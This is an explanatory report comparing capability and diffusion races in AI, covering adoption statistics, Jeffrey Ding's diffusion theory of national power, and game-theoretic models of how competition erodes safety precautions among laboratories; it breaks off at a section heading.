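# Racing pressure when AI advantage comes from diffusion rather than frontier capability

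## Two ways to lead in AI: building the best models and putting them to use

The artificial intelligence (AI) that companies sell today consists mostly of large models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, images and code and can then answer questions, write software or do office work. Companies and governments can compete by trying to build a better model than anyone else has, or by trying to get more use out of existing models. Politicians and newspapers tend to call both "the AI race", although the two have mostly different competitors and may carry different dangers.

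A capability race is a competition to be the first to build a more powerful AI model than any rival has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in one. When one of them releases a model that writes better code than the others' models, the other two hurry to release something that beats it. Only a handful of companies can afford the chips, data centres and researchers needed to build a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time).

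Diffusion is the economists' word for the spread of a technology among its possible users, through purchase, installation, training and reorganised work. In a diffusion race, rivals compete to put AI into use sooner, more widely or more deeply than each other. For example, two insurance companies might rent the same model from the same supplier, and each try to be the first to settle claims with it, because customers like quick payment and clerks cost money. Neither insurer needs the best model in the world, only one that can read a claim form. An adopter is a firm, agency or army that uses a technology made by others, and thousands of adopters race at once, including manufacturers, banks, local governments, ministries and armed forces. National governments also race on behalf of whole economies. China's government has set numerical targets for AI use, and the political scientist Jeffrey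 Ding argues that national advantage comes more from spreading a technology than from inventing it.

### Who leads in capability

The usual measures of who builds the best models are benchmark scores and release dates. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, that testers give to every model and grade the same way. Comparing when each laboratory's models first reach a given score gives the lead in months. If one laboratory's model reaches 80% in March and a rival's does so in September, the rival is six months behind on that benchmark. This method misses models that companies keep in-house and overstates the ability of models tuned to a popular test.

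At the start of December 2026, three American companies led in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while commentators argue over whether China lags by weeks or months. Dozens of Chinese developers follow them, and many publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One of these developers, the food-delivery company Meituan, released a model in June 2026 that was trained entirely on Chinese chips.

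### Who leads in use

Use is harder to measure, and the result depends on what is counted. The widest comparison between countries comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) during a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymised data from its own software, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Two news reports give the results for April to June 2026: IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), in Chinese, and RYT9's report of 28 September 2026, in Thai. The table combines these results with Microsoft's earlier figures.

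| Economy | First half of 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 73.3% (April–June 2026) |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 64.3% (April–June 2026) |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% (January–March 2026) |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 42.2% (January–March 2026) |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% (April–June 2026) |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% (April–June 2026) |
| Germany | 26.5% | 31.1% (January–March 2026) |
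| Japan | 16.7% | 24.7% (April–June 2026) |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% (January–March 2026) |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% (January–March 2026) |
| World | 15.1% | 18.8% (April–June 2026) |

The United States, home of all three leading laboratories, ranks 21st in AI adoption. South Korea was just behind it in the first half of 2025 and more than seven points ahead a year later. An American product is part of the reason. Microsoft links South Korea's jump in late 2025 to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models had. A more capable model built in one country can thus raise adoption in another.

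The Chinese row is hard to accept as it stands. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted more than 700 million users, or over 50%, by the end of June 2026. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives the centre's count six months earlier as 602 million, or 42.8%. These figures imply a base of about 1.4 billion, so the centre divides by the whole population, including small children. Microsoft divides by the working-age population, and its 16.4% comes to roughly 160 million people.

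The data firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps in China in May 2026, and 382 million for the chatbot Doubao alone (TechNode, 2026), so Microsoft's estimate is almost certainly far too low. Likely reasons are that Microsoft covers only selected websites and apps and has limited data for parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes. The official count may be too high. It is also an estimate, as 王 (2026) notes in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, and a government with adoption targets has an interest in a high number. Still, QuestMobile's lower figure is about 35% of all Chinese people, compared with 33.0% of working-age Americans on Microsoft's measure. It is unclear which country has the larger share of people using AI, and Microsoft's ranking cannot settle the question.

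Counting users also treats a person who asked a chatbot one question all quarter the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. According to QuestMobile, the average user opened an AI app 92.7 times a month and spent only 183 minutes there, about two minutes a visit and six minutes a day. The common measure for firms is the share that use AI at all. China's industry ministry says that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan do, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). A factory that inspects every part with AI cameras and a factory whose sales office drafts emails with a chatbot would both count towards that 30%.

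Token counts come closer to measuring how intensively people use AI. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, in which suppliers measure what models read and write. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reported that China's daily total rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported that it had passed 500 trillion by June. The total more than tripled in three months, while the official number of users grew by about a sixth in six. Either each user was consuming far more or the two token totals do not cover the same traffic. Heavier use is plausible, because an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software itself) uses many more tokens than a conversation does. Token counts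 can therefore rise sharply even if no new people or firms adopt AI.

Price affects which models people use, but benchmark tables leave it out. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $11.25. Xinhua reported that Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for thirteen consecutive weeks up to late July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. OpenRouter's figures don't include large companies' direct purchases from Anthropic or OpenAI, so this lead is only among buyers who shop around.

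### Real rivals run both races

Observers often describe the United States and China as running different races. JPMorganChase describes American strategy as focused on frontier capability and Chinese strategy as focused on deployment at scale. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

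This describes government priorities fairly well but fits companies less closely. Brookings notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk of reaching general intelligence. Osaji acknowledges that Beijing still invests in AI innovation. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, much of it on data centres, which can either train new models or run existing ones for customers. American companies also compete for users abroad. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes a race between the United States and China to promote adoption of their national models, with DeepSeek gaining ground across Africa.

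Classifying decisions by race is more useful than classifying countries, because a single product launch can be part of both races. It may set a new best score and also make customers rush to install the product. A laboratory that shortens its tests to release a model before a rival is under capability pressure, and an insurer that skips a trial period to automate before a competitor is under diffusion pressure, whatever country either is from.

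### More harm and lower standards

In this report, the safety standard is the level of testing, protection and oversight that people actually apply, whether it comes from a law, an industry code or one organisation's habits. Rules that nobody follows don't count towards it. Erosion is a fall in the safety standard caused by competition.

Harm can rise without any erosion. Go back to the insurers, with invented numbers. Ten companies use the model to decide a million claims a year. The model wrongly refuses 1% of them, and clerks who review the refusals catch 90% of these mistakes, so 1,000 people a year lose money they were owed. In general,

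$$H = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

where $H$ is the number of people harmed, $N$ the number of claims, $e$ the model's error rate and $c$ the share of errors that the clerks catch. Here are three ways the next year might go.

| | Claims | Model's error rate | Errors caught | People harmed | Harmed per million claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 1% | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
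| Twice the users | 2 million | 1% | 90% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Fewer checks | 1 million | 1% | 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Better model, fewer checks | 1 million | 0.5% | 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Harm doubles when the number of users doubles, even though every insurer is as careful as before. It also doubles when insurers become less careful and run fewer checks. The number of victims is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether insurers have become less careful.

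Dividing by the number of claims distinguishes those two years, but accident rates alone can miss a fall in the standard. In the bottom row, the supplier has halved the model's error rate while the insurers have cut back their reviews, and the rate of harm is unchanged. The standard has still fallen, because the better model would have halved the number of victims if the insurers had kept up their reviews. Direct evidence comes from the checks themselves, such as how many refusals a clerk reads, how long a trial runs, and who can stop a launch.

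Less review counts as erosion, in the sense used here, only if competition caused it. An insurer might also review less because its model has become more reliable or because a recession has shrunk its budget. Evidence that competition was the cause could include managers saying they cut a review to keep up with a competitor, or companies in sheltered markets keeping reviews that more exposed companies dropped.

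This matters more for a diffusion race than for a capability race, because a diffusion race by definition increases the amount of use, $N$. Incidents can rise with use even if standards don't fall, so a rising count alone doesn't prove that standards are slipping. Whether the incident rate rises or falls can also depend on the denominator. Tokens processed in China grew far faster than users did, so the rate could fall per token while rising per user.

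The remedies also differ. If harm grows only because use grows, the benefits have probably grown too, and it may make sense to improve the model or compensate the victims. If harm grows because each insurer has reduced its checking to match the others, a rule that binds all of them could help, since none would lose customers by obeying it.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions organise the comparison of cases from here on. They are this reference's own device and not an established test.

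A laboratory with an unreleased model decides for itself how long to test it, except where the law limits that choice. For the insurers, several parties set the safety standard: the supplier chooses the default settings, each insurer decides how many clerks to keep, and a regulator may require a human signature on every refusal. If each insurer chooses alone, one that cuts its reviews can undercut the rest on price. If the regulator requires the signature and enforces the rule, the insurers have to compete on something else.

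An insurer whose AI model overpays claims loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to fix the fault. But if the model rejects valid claims, the policyholders bear the loss, at least until they sue or switch insurers. Economists call this kind of loss external harm when it falls on people other than the risk-taker and the risk-taker does not pay for it.

Some harms take longer to show than others. A policyholder who is wrongly refused may complain within days, but a model might slowly overcharge one group of customers for years before anyone notices, and by then competing insurers may have bought the same model.

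Some steps in deploying or releasing AI are harder to undo than others. An insurer that still employs its claims clerks can switch a model off on a Friday and return the claims to them on Monday. If it has dismissed the clerks and thrown out the old procedures, going back could take a year. A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot undo the release, because it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

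## The argument that national advantage comes from spread, not invention

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that when a wave of inventions lets one great power overtake another, the winner is the country whose ordinary businesses adopt the new technology most widely, whichever country invented it. Ding is concerned mainly with economic power. He told the podcast host Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that a country can convert economic strength into military strength and prestige.

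### How a technology makes a country richer

A general-purpose technology is useful in most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and Ding thinks AI is another. He does not count electric cars. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he points out that advances in AI are changing the electric car industry, but not the other way around. He therefore doubts that China's lead in electric cars will do much for its long-run growth.

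Breadth matters because of the way productivity adds up. Economists use the term total factor productivity for how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Its growth across a whole economy is roughly

$$g = \sum_i s_i \, g_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of industry $i$ in the economy and $g_i$ is that industry's own productivity growth. To take invented numbers, suppose a glamorous new industry makes up 4% of the economy and doubles its productivity. The country gains about 4%. A duller technology that adds 10% in industries making up 80% of the economy gains it 8%. Small differences in growth also compound. If two economies start level and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the faster one is nearly half as big again after forty years.

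The gains come late because firms must do more than buy the technology. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which they couldn't do until there were central power stations. Ding told Schneider that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society. Habit also slows adoption. Schneider cites the historian Elting Morison, who wrote that ironmakers had everything they needed to switch to steel in 1857 but hesitated for decades because steel threatened the customs and ranks of their trade.

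Somebody in each business has to adapt the technology, so Ding puts great weight on training. He uses "skill infrastructure" to mean the education and training systems that widen the base of engineers who can work with a particular technology. These systems fill vacancies and help the technology's makers and users share information. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate about the book in the journal *Asia Policy*. In his reply there, Ding noted that the form of training has changed, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third.

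In the book, Ding argues against the leading-sector theory, in which a country rises by monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing new industries. On that view, the gains come soon after the invention, and a country needs brilliant inventors and first-rate laboratories more than large numbers of competent engineers. A government that accepts this theory will pay for cutting-edge research and try to stop the results from leaking to rivals. Ding sees this reasoning behind American export controls on advanced AI chips, and thinks the United States should instead concentrate on spreading the use of AI across its economy.

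### Britain, America and Japan

Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands in the first industrial revolution, between roughly 1780 and 1840. The leading-sector explanation credits cotton, because new machines such as the spinning jenny and the water frame made textiles the growth industry of the period. Ding objects mainly to the timing. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of Ding's book, British productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after those machines appeared. That delay fits the slow spread of iron machinery and factory methods through many trades better than a windfall from textiles. Ding also cites economic historians who trace Britain's advantage to its many technically literate machinists and mechanics rather than to a few inventors like James Watt.

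The timing is evidence against cotton as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that skills made the difference. Britain also had cheap coal and won a long war against France in those decades, and one country's history isn't enough to separate the effects of these factors.

Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain in both the size of its economy and output per person. A theory based on leading sectors would have favoured Germany, the other challenger, because its firms and scientists dominated chemicals. Ding credits the American success to interchangeable manufacturing, which used machine tools to make parts so alike that any of them would fit any unit. The method spread to industries making sewing machines, bicycles and many other devices. Other countries had better research centres, but American land-grant universities taught practical mechanical engineering across the country.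 Even in chemicals, Ding told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, Germany dominated the research but its universities failed to develop chemical engineering as the Americans did. The United States also had a larger population than Germany or Britain, which helps to explain the size of its economy but not its higher output per person.

Japan is the most useful case because many people expected it to overtake the United States and it did not. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy. Henry Kissinger warned in *The Washington Post* that Japan would eventually turn its economic strength into military power. Japan did lead in several of the new industries, but its total factor productivity reached only about 90% of the American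 level before stalling in the 1990s.

Ding notes that Japanese industries that produced information technology kept pace with their American counterparts in productivity, but those that used a lot of it lagged far behind in productivity growth. Ding traces the gap to training. Japan built strong software departments at a few universities, while the more decentralised American system created computer science courses widely and drew students from abroad.

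This is Ding's best evidence, because a nationwide problem such as bad monetary policy would probably have slowed both groups of industries. He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. But the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of software skills. Many of the industries that used computers were services, and Japan's rules protecting small shops from large competitors could have held back productivity however many programmers the country trained.

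In his *Asia Policy* review, David Kang doubts that Japan's failure to catch up needs a technological explanation. He says Japan had 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States had 350 million, so Japan would have needed three times the American income per head to match the American economy. The United States actually had about 250 million people in 1990, but Japan would still have needed twice the American income per head. Ding replies that he measures power by size and efficiency together. He writes that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%.

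Those two percentages cannot come from the same measure. A country with half another's population and 85% of its income per head has an economy a little over 40% as large. The 71% probably reflects the very strong yen of those years. Kang is right that Japan was never close to overtaking the United States in size. Ding's comparison of industries still explains well why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, which is a narrower claim.

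### The statistical test and the critics

Ding studies only three revolutions, so he adds a statistical chapter that covers more countries. It examines how training in software engineering relates to computerisation, meaning how widely a country uses computers. The chapter cannot test whether wider use of a technology lifts one great power above another, because there have been too few changes of leadership for statistical analysis.

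Earlier research on computers supports part of the argument. Caselli and Coleman (2001), in *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, used countries' imports of computer equipment between 1970 and 1990 to measure adoption. They found that adoption was higher in countries with more human capital, the economists' term for education and skills. It was also higher in countries that traded manufactures openly with rich countries, invested heavily, protected property rights and had small farm sectors. Human capital was therefore one influence among several, and it is a much broader category than the specialised engineering training in Ding's theory.

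In Drezner and colleagues, Ding's reviewers mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but they question how useful his theory is in practice. Daniel Drezner argues that it works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably predict which new technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have begun to use patents to measure how general a technology is, by counting the fields in which inventors mention it. Drezner's objection has less force for AI than for a technology still in the laboratory, since many kinds of business already use AI.

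Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find a similar weakness in the account of training. Ding doesn't specify which training arrangements work, so a reader could conclude that any country where a technology spread must have had good training. Ding concedes that he leaves the arrangements open but says their function has stayed the same. He suggests decentralised systems may respond faster when the demand for skills changes, but leaves that for others to test.

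Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics. If power changes hands decades after the decisions that caused the shift, few politicians will care about those decisions. Ding replies that the benefits of wide diffusion are spread across the public, while help for a chosen industry goes to a narrower group. This helps to explain why governments keep favouring leading sectors even if he is right.

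The historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. This matters because counts of AI users in China conflict, and the theory that the country using AI most widely gains the advantage is hard to apply when nobody knows which country that is.

### How well AI fits the pattern

Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern as earlier technologies, so he argues that the contest between the United States and China will depend on how well each spreads AI through its economy over many decades. In the book he rates the United States as better placed, because its computer scientists and AI specialists are more widely distributed. He thinks Communist Party direction will make China worse at adoption, because small and medium-sized firms have to take up a general-purpose technology for their own commercial reasons. He cites the Soviet Union as a precedent. It trained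 huge numbers of scientists and launched Sputnik, but a 1969 CIA report found that it lacked fast ways of spreading inventions through its economy. He recommends that the United States train more average AI engineers, who can adapt an existing model to a particular company's needs. He told The GW Hatchet not to expect significant productivity gains before 2030.

Diffusion matters more than invention only if rivals can catch up with an invention quickly, and at the moment they can. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) that Google had taken first place on its index of model ability on 28 October. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's newest model. The true leads may be longer, because the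 index covers only released models.

Prices also fall quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much steeper than average. A business that waits a year can therefore buy the same ability for far less, even if its country has no leading laboratory.

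Programmers took up AI early, so software is a good place to look for the delay between buying a tool and benefiting from it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find customers for it. Factory owners saw a similar delay when they bought electric motors before rearranging their factories. Still, a 30% rise in releases within a few years is fast compared with electrification.

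Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a similar view of the whole economy in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. For example, a test can show whether a program works, but there is no such test for a new way of organising a hospital ward. Their essay makes an argument rather than measuring these effects, though Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results are what one would expect if the argument were right.

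The strongest evidence for rapid diffusion is the number of users. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, cites ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But Ding's lag of several decades is about reorganising work, and a person can sign up for a chatbot without doing that.

### AI that speeds up AI research

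Wei and Solingen raise a deeper doubt by asking whether AI is a special case, because it may drive its own spread. It may also drive its own invention, because AI models can write code and run experiments for the people building the next model, whereas an electric motor could not design a better power station. The laboratory with the best model would then do research faster and use each better model to speed up its research further. A small lead in capability could grow until skilful adoption elsewhere was not enough to make up for it.

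The evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic. In May, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its argument had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially. METR also thought that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was not very informative, partly because the sample was small. By November METR had seen internal data, and in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its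 own safety policy, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Faster progress makes a lead of a given length worth more. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month lead contains as much progress as a twelve-month lead used to. But the lead doesn't necessarily take longer to close, because a rival following the same path six months behind still reaches the leader's present level in six months. The lead lengthens only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. METR's estimate covers one company, so it cannot show whether that is happening.

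The leader would also have to keep its best model to itself. When a laboratory sells its model, rival researchers can use it too, and the laboratory's remaining advantage is its unreleased models and its larger supply of chips to run them on.

The speed-up may have a ceiling too, because writing code is only part of research. If other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, even instant coding can only double the amount of research they finish. The limit is $1/q$, where $q$ is the share of time that the other work takes. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, uses a model of this kind to estimate how much faster Anthropic's research is going from the increase in code its staff produce. When code output grows beyond the limit, either AI is shortening the other work too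 or people are writing code that they would once have thought not worth the effort. We can't tell which from the amount of code alone.

### What would have to be true

Diffusion decides which country gains the advantage if rivals can match the leader's models much faster than organisations can learn to use them. Rivals now trail by weeks or months. If AI takes even ten years to change how most organisations work, being six months behind in capability does a country little harm compared with training its workers badly.

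A sustained speed-up of research in one laboratory or a restriction on access could undermine this argument. South Koreans who took up GPT-5, for example, could lose it if OpenAI or the American government withdrew it. Wei and Solingen warn that dependence on foreign platforms can hold back a country's diffusion. Open-weight models reduce the risk because nobody can recall them once they are released.

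AI could also shorten the time that organisations need to adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "rapid diffusion" view, in which even partial automation of intellectual work speeds up later adoption, so the decades that electricity took to spread are a poor guide. An AI agent that could rewrite a company's procedures, connect its old databases and train its staff would remove much of the work that Ding assigns to engineers. In the "slow diffusion" view, however capable AI became, its adoption would still have to wait for regulators' approval, new infrastructure and answers to questions of liability. If the rapid view is right, having the best model would lead to wide use, and the race to build the best model would largely merge with the race to spread AI through the economy.

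Ding's theory does not cover capabilities that matter without wide use, such as a new way of breaking into a rival's computer systems. A country with a lead of a few months could have enough time to use one.

Where Ding's conditions hold, a government has less reason to hurry than talk of a race suggests. A country that spent an extra year testing AI in its hospitals would reach the same point a year later, in a process that takes decades. A company has far less time, because a competitor with a cheaper service can take its customers within months.

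## How a race for the most capable model weakens safety

The best-known model of an AI capability race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. A team can finish sooner by skimping on precautions, but if the winner skimps too much, it causes a disaster and nobody gains anything.

### The Armstrong model

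Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that outcome at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Differences in skill usually decide the race when $\mu$ is 10, whatever precautions the teams take, but the least careful team almost always wins when $\mu$ is 0.1.

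Suppose two teams have $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one then cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. Once both have reached 0.5, neither gains by cutting further, since a team that went on alone to 0.4 would lower its payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team gains by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if neither had cut its safety. Economists call this a race to the bottom, in which every rival lowers its safety standard although all would be better off if none did.

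The general result follows from the same comparison. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, because the AI works with probability $s$ in either case and the team loses $e$ when the rival owns it. The cost is the extra risk $\varepsilon$ in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability $1/n$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

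$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, where $e$ is enmity and $n$ is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. Increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the risk of disaster to 80%. Keeping two teams but lowering enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 1 and eliminates the risk.

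Knowledge makes things worse. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with $\mu = 1$.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because caution would leave it little chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, risk-taking depends on the size of the lead, $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level at least $\Delta$ lower, which gives it a payoff of at most $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1 - e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. The leader is therefore secure once it has cut its own safety to $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, that safety level is 0.1, which means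 a 90% chance of disaster.

This result is worrying for the present race, in which the leaders are only weeks or months apart and testers publish their scores. But the laboratories do not see each other's unreleased models, so their situation is somewhere between the last two rows.

Adding teams can reduce risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is more likely to contain a strong team that can be careful and still win. With $\mu = 5$ and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

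Enmity is probably higher between governments than between companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that some people expect the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI) to dominate the world. A government that believes this will see a rival's success as close to a disaster, so its enmity $e$ will be near 1. Rendall et al. warn that such a race could weaken both safety practice and regulation. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, American talk of a race could help create the enmity it assumes.

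### Budgets, prizes and repeated choices

Armstrong and his co-authors leave out money, and each of their teams chooses only once. Three models from 2026 change one or the other.

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources, such as engineers, between speed and safety. If more firms share an industry's fixed pool of resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

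Each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives Dziuda's explanation: a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose the first AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of a catastrophe is 60%. Even a firm certain of winning can expect only $0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 200 = -80$. But if four rivals race regardless, a firm that stays out expects $-120$, while a firm that joins and wins one time in five expects $-112$. Each firm therefore joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

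Racing pressure can explain why an executive who warns of catastrophe would still spend billions on AI without being a hypocrite. It also complicates the case for limiting computing power. In a market below the critical size, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Above that size, it raises the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the pressure. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety. Each laboratory asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the danger before the delay is worthwhile. If one rule bound them all, the answer would be

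$$r$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the same profits a month later. A laboratory racing against others requires much more:

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, $\pi$ is the share of the industry's final value that the winner receives as a prize, and $\kappa$ measures how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning it. The first term is $Nr$ rather than $r$ because each laboratory counts only $1/N$ of the danger its own speed adds. With three laboratories and Gan's figures, the common rule requires a month to remove 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over time). A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

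In this calculation, three racing laboratories finish the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. These percentages are not forecasts, since the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The large role of the contest follows partly from that choice. Averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed, the contest explains 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule in the main case, but 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

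Models differ on whether one company's caution slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps, and speed up if it is small. With Gan's main figures, a small act of restraint by one laboratory does not affect the others, and a large one slows them only partly.

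When firms choose repeatedly, they can show restraint without an agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. A firm that gets ahead of this knowledge exposes both to disaster. Both firms race if the danger is low, and both keep pace with safety knowledge out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

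Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, which seems to contradict the earlier result that ignorance is safer. The results differ because firms in the two models can do different things with the information. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once, so knowing its rival's position only tells it how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival that speeds up, but only once they notice. A laboratory that works on an unreleased model for six months can therefore build a lead before anyone responds. Their assumption that firms can respond better fits laboratories that release several models a year, so the case for secrecy as a safety measure looks weak.

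### An experiment with 340 people

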